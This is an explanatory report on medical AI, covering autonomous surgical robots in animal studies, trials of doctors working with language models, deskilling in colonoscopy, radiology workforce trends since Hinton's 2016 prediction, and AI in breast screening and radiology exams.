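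The surgeon controlled the instruments for 56 minutes in the first operation and 32 in the second, excluding long pauses to reposition or recalibrate the robot. In the second pig, some bile leaked and the liver bled a little, and the team treated both with suction and an electric current. The four people who answered a survey afterwards rated the system's readiness for patients 2.5 out of 5 on average. They complained of its short reach, limited strength and occasional overheating.

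The study's tests suggest that operating through the humanoid is less precise than using a purpose-built surgical robot, although Shanglei Liu, one of the surgeons, said it was just as precise. Thirteen surgeons did a standard training exercise, moving pegs across a board. They averaged 118 seconds and about one error with the Xi, the latest da Vinci robot they had, and 560 seconds and about six errors with the humanoid. They were slower still with hand-held instruments of the kind the humanoid was using, averaging 878 seconds.

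The humanoid is much cheaper and smaller than a da Vinci, and the San Diego team hopes that surgeons will use such robots to reach patients in remote places. Every operation would still take up a surgeon's time. Robots may be more likely to displace the assistant at the bedside. Michael Yip, who helped lead the study, says that one of the team's goals is an autonomous surgical assistant. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes one that has worked beside a human surgeon on artificial organs, lifting the liver to expose the gallbladder while the surgeon operates. Trainee surgeons often do this job, and it is part of how they learn.

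### Autonomy in living animals

Robots have also done parts of operations by themselves on living animals. In 2022, the developers of a robot called STAR reported that it had stitched together the ends of cut bowel, using markers on the tissue and planning software written for that task. The Chinese University of Hong Kong reports that in 2025 its team trained a robot in a computer simulation and then tested it on a live animal, where it pulled back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel.

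Yee and colleagues went further in September 2026, when their robot removed the appendix from living rabbits. Several members of the team, including Yee, work for Rosota, a company in Seoul.

Yee and colleagues' main innovation was a way to collect training data. A da Vinci robot can record the surgeon's movements, but operations with hand-held instruments leave only a video. Surgeons in the United States used hand-held instruments for about three-quarters of keyhole abdominal operations between 2012 and 2019. Yee and colleagues clipped a small set of sensors to the instruments to record their position and angle and whether the jaws were open. A surgeon operated on four rabbits, repeating the movements many times, which gave 849 usable demonstrations lasting 135 minutes in total. If hospitals fitted such sensors, ordinary operations could supply some of the data that surgical AI lacks.

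The robot's model took in the camera picture and the positions of the instruments and output the next movements of two robot arms, but it was not a language model. The researchers also tried GR00T-H, a medical robotics model that handles language as well as images and movement, after training it further on their demonstrations. In a simulator, none of its 24 saved versions closed the instrument's jaws on the tissue.

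The test used four other rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments and handed control to the robot, which was to grip the appendix, lift it, bring in the second instrument and cut with an electric current. In three rabbits, it finished in 34, 17 and 15 seconds without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, a safety program stopped one of the arms at the handover because its joints were in an awkward position, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation with no visible abnormality.

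The robot could make the right movements, but the surgeon had to press a key to tell it when to start each of the four stages. The researchers had built a program to recognise the stage from the video, but on the live rabbits its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6 per cent of the time, about the same as picking a stage at random.

None of the earlier autonomous soft-tissue operations that Yee and colleagues discuss involved a human patient, but the work has progressed quickly. In 2022, the STAR robot needed markers and hand-written plans. In 2026, a robot learned from a little over two hours of demonstrations how to remove a rabbit's appendix.

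### What a living patient adds

Unlike dead tissue, a living patient moves with each breath. In San Diego, the pigs' breathing shifted the ports, the points around which the instruments have to pivot. This movement and slight drift in the robot's base were part of the reason the team had to stop and recalibrate. The surgeon at the console could see the problem and wait, but an autonomous robot would have to detect the movement and either adjust to it or stop.

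Living tissue also bleeds. Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H with red dye in place of blood, and it performed well despite the change of colour. But the dye did not simulate a torn artery, which keeps bleeding until someone finds the source and closes it. The blood can cover the structures the robot needs to see, and the robot has to respond within seconds.

Training on dead tissue may also be of limited use for learning to operate on living tissue. Yee and colleagues tested whether it helped to train a model on 533 demonstrations on dead rabbits before training it on live demonstrations. This reduced the model's errors when they used only a quarter of the live demonstrations, but made almost no difference when they used half or all of them.

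Unusual anatomy is another problem. A robot that learns from a few dozen gallbladders will see few with the unexpected scarring that surgeons find in about 5 in 100, and it may see no examples of rarer problems. A variation found in 1 patient in 100 has about a 71 per cent chance of not appearing in any of 34 training cases. More recordings would help, and robots could share them so that each learned from far more unusual patients than any surgeon meets, but someone would first have to operate on those patients and record the operations.

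Krieger told Science Friday that in an emergency a supervising surgeon "could always stop and take over". The supervisor would have to be able to do the whole operation, including switching to one large cut if necessary, so the hospital would need fewer surgeons only if one could watch several robots. Suppose a surgeon watches three robots, and each needs rescuing in 5 operations out of 100. Two or more would need rescuing in the same set of three operations about 0.7 per cent of the time. That is more than twice the risk of injury to the main bile duct in ordinary surgery, although not every pair of rescues would overlap and a second surgeon could be on call. If robots needed help in only 1 operation in 100, the figure would fall to 0.03 per cent, and having one surgeon watch three robots might be reasonable. Robots could displace surgeons this way long before any robot reached level 5.

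### How many operations would show that a robot is safe?

Suppose a robot causes a serious injury in a fraction *p* of its operations. The chance that it gets through *n* operations without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 per cent, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is lower than *p*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance is exactly 5 per cent:

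(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

| Operations in a row without a serious injury | Upper bound on the injury rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row corresponds to SRT-H's eight gallbladders. It uses the exact formula because the shortcut is inaccurate for so few operations. Even if the eight operations had been on patients, a perfect record could not have ruled out a serious injury rate of almost a third.

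Surgeons injure the main bile duct in about 1 operation in 300, or roughly 0.3 per cent. To show that a robot's rate is lower, researchers would need about 1,000 operations without a single such injury. A robot exactly as safe as the surgeons would cause about three injuries in 1,000 operations and would have only a 5 per cent chance of causing none. Even a robot three times as safe would have just a 37 per cent chance of causing none. A realistic test therefore has to allow for some injuries, which means it needs more operations. Showing a rate below 0.3 per cent takes about 1,600 operations if there is one injury and about 2,100 if there are two.

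A direct comparison needs even more patients. A randomised trial would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a robot had doubled the injury rate from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent.

These numbers are large for a surgical trial but small compared with the number of operations performed. American surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, or nearly 2,000 a day. Hospitals running the same version of a robot's software could also pool their results, whereas one surgeon's good record is weak evidence of how well another will do. Once regulators allowed robots to operate on people under supervision, the evidence could build up fast.

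Researchers assessing a surgical robot's record would have to count how often the supervisors took over, as well as the injuries. A major change to the software would make earlier results less relevant. A good record in gallbladder surgery wouldn't show that a robot could repair a heart valve, so each kind of operation would need its own evidence. Researchers would have little more than two years to collect it before Musk's date.

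## Does a doctor with a model do better than either alone?

Doctors' organisations want a physician to check whatever a model advises. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". Such checks improve accuracy only if doctors correct more mistakes than they introduce.

To show whether doctors and models do better together, a study must score the doctor alone, the model alone and the two together. If the pair does better than the model alone, the model is augmenting the doctor, and patients have a good reason to want both. If the pair does only as well as the model, the argument for keeping a doctor in that task must rest on something else, such as the need to examine the patient or to have somebody take responsibility for the result. If the pair does worse, the hospital is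 paying for a doctor and getting poorer answers, which is an argument for replacing the doctor with the model.

### The GPT-4 trial

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) reports an early trial that compared physicians alone, physicians with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians in internal, emergency and family medicine wrote management plans for up to five cases based on real patients. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 as well as ordinary reference sources. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0 per cent on average, those without it 35.7 per cent, and GPT-4 alone 43.7 per cent.

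Doctors scored higher with GPT-4 than without it, but not measurably higher than GPT-4 alone. The comparison with GPT-4 alone used only 25 of its answers, too few to rule out a difference of several points in either direction. The marking did not penalize wrong advice, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit of having GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7.

Only about a quarter of the physicians used such models every week, so inexperience may have held them back. But inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in 2026 generalists with access to GPT-5.4 still scored lower on electronic consultations than frontier models working alone.

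### Forty-six skin doctors and CORA

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how doctors use a model's advice. The team, led from the German Cancer Research Center, recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Three were residents, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 written multiple-choice questions about skin disease, without seeing patients.

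For each question, the doctor first chose an answer alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a clinical retrieval tool that combines dermatology guidelines and a textbook with a general-purpose model, Llama-4 Scout. The doctor read the passages CORA cited, judged whether each supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Nobody had told the doctors that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

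Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and 37 of the 46 doctors improved. Readers can also use the published counts to work out what happened when doctor and tool disagreed.

| First answers | Decisions | Doctor right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the doctor right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | 736 | 608 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. If the doctors had copied all its answers, they would have scored about five percentage points higher. They avoided 31 of CORA's 92 mistakes but ended up wrong in 67 decisions where it was right.

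Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, accounts for some of the errors. In 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor switched to a wrong answer. The citations seem to have mattered a lot. Doctors gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a passage supported CORA's wrong one, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. A passage can look like proof because it is about the right disease or drug, even if it lacks the fact needed to answer the question.

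These numbers are small, and the doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so doctors already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to think the passages supported it. Chanda and colleagues emphasise the danger of following wrong advice, but these doctors ended up with more wrong answers by rejecting correct advice. In 61 cases, a doctor got the question wrong and then rejected CORA's correct answer.

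The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try. It also used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough material. But Llama-4 Scout was far from the best model available. GPT-5 got about 93 per cent right on the larger set these questions came from, so it would have left the doctors even fewer mistakes to correct.

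### What a less accurate doctor can add

Suppose a doctor is right in 70 per cent of cases and a model in 85 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, both will be right in 59.5 on average, only the model in 25.5, only the doctor in 10.5, and neither in 4.5. The team's accuracy depends on what the doctor does when they disagree:

team accuracy = model's accuracy + mistakes the doctor corrects − right answers the doctor spoils

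| What the doctor does | Team accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always accepts the model's answer | 85% |
| Uses their own answer in a random fifth of cases | 82% |
| Uses their own answer in a random half of cases | 77.5% |
| Uses their own answer whenever the model is wrong, and only then | 95.5% |

Overriding the model at random lowers accuracy because it replaces the model's answer, which is right 85 per cent of the time, with the doctor's, which is right 70 per cent of the time. A doctor who can always tell when the model is wrong does much better than either alone, but still gets 4.5 cases in 100 wrong because they don't know the answer either.

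Real doctors fall somewhere in between. The doctor in our example has 10.5 chances to correct the model and 25.5 chances to replace its right answer with a wrong one. To improve on the model, the doctor must be more than 2.4 times as likely to insist on their own answer when it is right as when it is wrong. The doctors using CORA kept their own answer 65 per cent of the time when they were right and the model was wrong, and 36 per cent of the time when the model was right and they were wrong, a ratio of 1.8. At those rates, the team in our example scores 82.7 per cent, better than the doctor alone but worse than the model alone.

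Assuming that the doctor's and the model's mistakes are unrelated overstates how much the doctor can add. In the skin study, doctors were right at first on 73 per cent of the questions that CORA got right but only 52 per cent of those it got wrong, presumably because some questions are hard for everyone. Better models are also harder to improve on. If the model in the example were right 95 per cent of the time, the doctor would have to be about eight times as likely to insist when right as when wrong to improve on the model, and even perfect judgement about when to insist would add only 3.5 percentage points.

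Doctors may not know how far to trust themselves, either. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 40 first-year residents who removed gallbladders from pigs. The residents whom outside raters scored lowest overrated themselves, and those with the best scores underrated themselves. Some of that pattern would appear by chance in any group sorted by score. Senior doctors can also misjudge a model, as when heart surgeons in the Stanford study changed their minds about its advice after reading a colleague's answer.

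### Eye specialists with AMIE

By this calculation, a doctor who is as accurate as the model can much more easily work with it to do better than either alone. The doctor only has to be slightly more likely to insist when right than when wrong. Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, found something like this with nine ophthalmologists and a version of Google's AMIE that had extra medical training, but none specific to eyes.

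Three ophthalmologists of different seniority assessed each of 100 written cases, which included a history, examination findings and test results. They then read AMIE's diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each one, and could revise their own. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right 83.0 per cent of the time. The ophthalmologists' first choice was right 83.7 per cent of the time on average before they saw AMIE's answers, and 87.3 per cent afterwards.

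| First-choice diagnosis right | Before AMIE | After AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 90% | 89% |
| Fellows | 78% | 86% |
| Consultants | 83% | 87% |

Doctors using AMIE therefore did better than either the doctors or AMIE alone, which neither the GPT-4 trial nor the skin study found. All nine doctors were practising in the field they were tested on. The fellows and consultants improved with the model, but the residents, who had started with the highest score, did not. The lead over AMIE alone was about four points on 100 cases, which could be partly luck. Here too, no doctor had a second try without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the second try itself. Other ophthalmologists had also written each case to lead to one diagnosis and included the eye examination findings.

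Newer models have presumably overtaken AMIE. If one of them got 95 per cent of these cases right, the same ophthalmologists would find it much harder to improve on its answers.

### Better answers and more confident mistakes

*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested doctors on rare diseases they could seldom diagnose alone. The paper's model, RaDaR, is an existing language model trained further on about 154,000 real and invented cases, so it is purpose-built rather than general-purpose. The trial included internists, neurologists and paediatricians from 28 Chinese hospitals, with a median of four years' experience. Each diagnosed five real cases from a Beijing hospital's records, first unaided and then with help.

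Of the 76 who finished, the 40 with internet search alone got 28.0 per cent right, and the 36 who also had RaDaR got 49.4 per cent right. Both groups had started at about 12 per cent, and they took about the same time. The trial doesn't report how RaDaR would have done alone. In a separate test on records from the Beijing hospital, its list of five diagnoses included the right one 66.9 per cent of the time, but that is easier than choosing a single diagnosis.

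The trial also barred the comparison group from using any language model, so it can't show that doctors need a specialised one. An open general-purpose model from OpenAI scored 62.1 per cent on the same test of five diagnoses, not far behind RaDaR.

Doctors using RaDaR were more confident when they were wrong, giving high confidence ratings to 65.9 per cent of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1 per cent in the other group. Although they made fewer mistakes, the published percentages imply that they made more confident mistakes, at about 33 per cent of all answers compared with about 20 per cent. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may start the wrong treatment instead of referring the patient to a specialist, as an unsure doctor might.

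### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

A doctor can correct a model only if they keep the skill to do so. Deskilling is the loss of a skill by people who come to rely on a machine for it. In a survey of American health workers, 77 per cent of physicians worried about this, according to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI is an image detector that marks suspicious spots on the screen, so the results apply to language models only by analogy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others.

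The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years' experience on average.

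Patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the AI was introduced, so something else may explain the fall. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended a screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the colon. The fall was largest at the centres that started with the highest detection rates, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period.

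Deskilling is also a less certain explanation because doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than before the centres had it. The AI may have only partly made up for the doctors' loss of skill, but busier clinics or different patients would also lower detection rates both with and without the AI.

In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may be shifting their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination. That would be reasonable while the AI is working, but risky if it fails. The Polish researchers reply that their work is "hypothesis-generating" and call for better trials.

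A separate trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

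| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but there was no clear gain or loss after its removal once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The result makes a fall as steep as Poland's unlikely for the experienced doctors, but a smaller fall is still plausible. The study did not count the smallest growths, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

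A Japanese-led study of more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years also found no decline in the quality of examinations done without AI, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study took place at one centre, included no beginners and had some of the AI's developers on its team. These results make rapid deskilling look less likely than the Polish figures alone suggested, but they provide little evidence about trainees who use AI from their first day.

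### Training people to supervise a model

If the accuracy of the doctor in the numerical example fell from 70 to 60 per cent, they would have to be about 3.8 times as likely to insist when right as when wrong, instead of 2.4. Nobody would notice the decline as long as the doctor followed the model and the model was right. It would show when the model was wrong or unavailable, which is when the hospital most needs the doctor's supervision.

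Trainees may never acquire the skill. They learn on routine cases, and a hospital would probably hand those to a model first. A future surgeon who has only approved a model's plans for gallstone patients may not recognise a patient who shouldn't have an operation. Two Israeli gastroenterologists, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, want trainees to have regular sessions with the AI off and formal tests of their unaided skill. Such training takes time, which reduces the savings from using the model.

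Surgeons have worried about lost skills before. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, said in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) that he once feared colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly". That is true of many complications, but surgeons removing a gallbladder may still have to switch to one large cut, so someone still has to know how to operate that way.

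### Will doctors drag down the results?

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an essay in JAMA, that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task that needs only thinking, a doctor who checks its work is likely to make it worse. They expect AI to be ready to do some such tasks by itself by 2030.

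Neal and Vinod Khosla's main evidence is a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone or the best doctors. The essay attributes these results to loss of skill and to distrust of advice from machines, which is strongest among experts. Neal Khosla runs an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

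The skin study and the GPT-4 trial fit this argument fairly well, and the ophthalmology study doesn't contradict it, because AMIE did no better than the doctors. The evidence on deskilling is much weaker than the evidence on distrust. Most of the experiments gave the doctor and the model the same written facts, which removes one of the doctor's main reasons to disagree with the model. A surgeon who has felt a patient's abdomen may be right to overrule a model that was given only a written description.

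A more hopeful explanation is that doctors use models badly because they haven't been taught how, or because the software presents its advice badly. Chanda and colleagues suggest warning doctors when a search has found little, showing whether a passage proves the answer or only covers the same subject, and requiring a check before a doctor changes their mind. Barone and colleagues propose a set procedure for cases where a surgeon and a model disagree. Nobody has yet shown that, when a model is better than the doctor, any of these changes would make the two together more accurate than the model alone. Training alone may not be enough. In one randomised trial that Chanda and colleagues cite, wrong advice from a language model lowered doctors' accuracy even though they had taken a course in using AI.

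Better interfaces could improve results a good deal without proving the essay wrong. Doctors using CORA would have scored 94 per cent if they had known exactly when to overrule it, so there was plenty of room for improvement. That room shrinks as models make fewer mistakes, and it may then make more sense to divide the cases between models and doctors than to have a doctor review every one. AMIE got every cornea case right but only two of the four eye tumours, though four is a very small sample. A hospital with enough data of this kind could let a model handle the problems it is best at and send the rest to specialists, who would then get less practice on ordinary cases.

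## Radiology: the prediction of 2016 and what happened to the jobs

Radiologists have faced a forecast that AI will replace them for longer than any other specialists. They interpret X-rays and other scans, and some also do image-guided procedures, such as removing a clot from an artery in the brain. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026). He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. Kawthalkar's *Should I have become a radiologist?* dates the remark to 24 November 2016, so even the ten-year deadline has passed.

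Hinton was talking about image classifiers, since chatbots like ChatGPT did not yet exist. These classifiers used deep learning, a method of making predictions from data, and its success with images had set off the AI boom of the time. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice made sense only if AI could read scans well, reading scans was most of the job, and hospitals wouldn't respond by ordering more scans. If those three things were true, a doctor who started training in 2016 would have qualified just as the work disappeared.

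In May 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he gave two reasons for the mistake. One was that demand for healthcare is elastic, so cheaper scans lead to more scans. The other was that his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who disliked people and did nothing but read scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, but he said he didn't know whether there would be fewer radiologists.

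### Posts, pay and shortages

The most complete employment figures come from Britain, where the heads of all NHS radiology departments answer a yearly survey. At the end of 2025, the NHS had the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultant (fully trained) radiologists, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. That was 4.3 per cent more than a year earlier, and growth since 2020 had averaged 3.9 per cent a year.

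The College estimates that Britain needs another 2,313 radiologists, a shortfall of 32 per cent, which it expects to reach 40 per cent by 2030. The College campaigns for more radiologists, and its figure is an estimate of need, not a count of vacancies. In the same census, 38 per cent of departments reported a recruitment freeze in 2025, twice the share in 2024, which the College blames on tight budgets. Radiologists can therefore struggle to find work despite the national shortage. One who passed the final exams in March 2025 found a job only in December, because hospitals kept cancelling posts. Hospitals still had more scans than their own staff could read, and in 2025 they spent £362 million on outside companies, extra shifts and temporary doctors, more than double the amount in 2021.

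The Mayo Clinic's main site in Minnesota has 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the US supply of radiologists to grow by 26 per cent over 30 years. Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Mayo is only one employer, and one year's pay can't show a trend, but neither figure suggests a profession in decline.

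Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, point to 600 unfilled jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, but those are for imaging technologists, who operate the scanners, rather than radiologists. AI that reads scans wouldn't do the technologists' work, and it could increase the need for them if faster reading led to more scans.

### What trainees are choosing

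Young doctors have not taken Hinton's advice. Britain has filled at least 99 per cent of its first-year radiology training places every year since 2013, and applications per place have risen from about 4 to 11. Some applicants will also have applied to other specialties.

American hospitals offered 1,230 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, up from 1,099 in 2018, according to the Association of Program Directors in Radiology. Its figures imply that the number of applicants peaked at about 2,350 in 2023 and fell to 2,072 for the 2026 round. The 2023 applicants applied before ChatGPT came out, so fear of AI may explain some of the fall. But there were still slightly more applicants for 2026 than in 2018, and well over one for every place.

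The next table shows the share of places filled in the main 2026 round. The radiology figures, from AuntMinnie (2026), cover only places that start in the first year after medical school, a small part of the total. The other figures come from Medical Economics (2026) and Credentialing Resource Center's *Key takeaways from Match Day 2026* (2026).

| Specialty | Places offered | Filled |
|---|---|---|
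| Psychiatry | 2,516 | 97.4% |
| Emergency medicine | 3,198 | 95.6% |
| Internal medicine | 11,632 | 95.2% |
| Diagnostic radiology, first-year places | 156 | 94.9% |
| Interventional radiology, first-year places | 70 | 94.3% |
| Family medicine | 5,491 | 83.6% |

Family medicine had the most trouble filling its places, although family doctors stress that machines can't replace their relationships with patients. Pay and working conditions probably matter more to students than the risk from AI. Interventional radiology, whose doctors perform procedures, had 70 first-year places, up from 52 the year before.

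Other specialties also expect shortages. The Association of American Medical Colleges projected in 2024 that the United States would be short of 10,100 to 19,900 surgeons by 2036. In Britain, the shortfall of clinical oncologists was 15 per cent in 2024 and could reach 19 per cent by 2029, according to Healthcare Management's *Challenges facing radiology and clinical oncology laid bare*. Such projections depend on assumptions about doctors' future productivity. A model of the effect of extra training places, commissioned by the Royal College of Radiologists, assumed that productivity would rise by 1.9 per cent a year, which would be far too low if AI brought a large gain.

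### Why the jobs held up

One explanation is that the tools have been too narrow to save much time. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 700 AI products for radiology by 2025, but a typical one looks for a single problem or takes a single measurement. One such tool at the Mayo Clinic saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per image, but only on kidney images, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

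The British census supports this explanation. Three-quarters of departments use AI, and over half use it to help interpret images. Of those, nearly three-quarters say it has had no effect on their workload. A program that flags a possible fracture saves little time if the radiologist still has to examine the whole image for everything else.

Radiologists' work other than reading scans has also protected their jobs, but only partly. Consultant radiologists in Britain spend 48 per cent of their time reading and reporting on scans, including sessions with trainees. They spend another 16 per cent in meetings where specialists plan patients' treatment, and the time these take has risen from about four hours a week in 2015 to more than six. They also advise other doctors, check requests for scans and teach. But if AI did all the reading and the other work stayed the same, 52 radiologists could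 do the work of 100. So Hinton's mistake about what radiologists do can't explain why their numbers grew.

Rising demand for scans can explain why hospitals still need radiologists. The number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by an average of 5.9 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025, faster than the number of radiologists. In the latest year it rose by 9 per cent in England. An ageing population is only part of the reason. The number of CT scans ordered from emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while emergency visits per head stayed about the same. The Royal College of Radiologists suspects that some doctors order a scan when a physical examination or a senior colleague's opinion would be enough.

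This fits Hinton's point that demand can grow, but not his explanation that AI has made reading scans cheaper and hospitals therefore scan more people. In Britain, most departments that use AI to interpret images say it hasn't reduced their workload, so it can't have made reading much cheaper. Demand for scans seems to have grown for other reasons.

Legal rules may matter too, because a doctor usually has to sign the report and so will look at the whole scan whatever the tool has found. That makes it hard to tell how much of the failure to save time is due to the tools being narrow and how much is due to the law. Payment rules are a less likely explanation, since NHS radiologists get a salary rather than a fee for each scan, and their numbers still grew.

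None of these employment figures isolates the effect of AI. To isolate it, a researcher could compare similar departments that adopted AI at different times and track their posts and pay for several years. Department heads' accounts of their workload are useful, but they are much weaker evidence and don't cover pay.

### Breast screening with most of the second readings gone

The best evidence that purpose-built AI can reduce radiologists' workload comes from breast screening. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or a system in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the highest-risk ones, aided by the AI's marks on the images.

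Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025 that radiologists did 44 per cent fewer mammogram readings in the group screened with AI than in the group screened without it (61,248 compared with 109,692). The radiologists also found more cancers with AI, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, while the rate of false alarms was almost the same.

Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them isn't always a benefit. A better test is how many women are diagnosed with cancer between screenings, since those are often cancers that screening missed. In results published in The Lancet in 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that the saving led to many more missed cancers.

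This is substitution in the sense used earlier, because the program did the job of most of the second readers. A radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial counted readings rather than hours or posts, so it doesn't show that any hospital could manage with 44 per cent fewer breast radiologists. American clinics, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, have no second reader to replace. But growth in demand is less likely to offset the saving here than elsewhere in radiology, because screening programmes invite women of certain ages at fixed intervals, and cheaper readings don't by themselves increase the number of women to invite.

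Purpose-built systems are also becoming less narrow. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a system published in Science as the first expert-level AI for medical images in general. Harrison.Rad 1.5, a model from the Australian company Harrison.ai, drafts a report from X-rays, earlier images and the patient's history. Axis Imaging News repeats the company's claim that, of the AI models the company evaluated, only this one passed part of the exam British radiologists take.

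The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulation of the exam that the company built itself. The version the model passed consists of 25 X-rays, all abnormal, so it can't show how often the model would report disease in a healthy patient. The company also simulated the older version of the exam, which tests this better because about half of its 30 images were normal. Neither version includes CT or MRI scans, which take up much of a radiologist's time.

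### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), gave five general-purpose models a harder test. Two radiologists chose 50 difficult cases (24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays), each with one definite diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. The models, four radiologists and four trainees each had to name the diagnoses. Experts who did not know whose answers they were reading gave 1 point for an exact answer and 0.5 for a partly correct one.

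Datta and colleagues ran this first test in August 2025. In November they gave the same cases to a new model and published the results as *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025).

| Reader | Average score |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, November 2025 | 51% in the ordinary app, 57% with more reasoning |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
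| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

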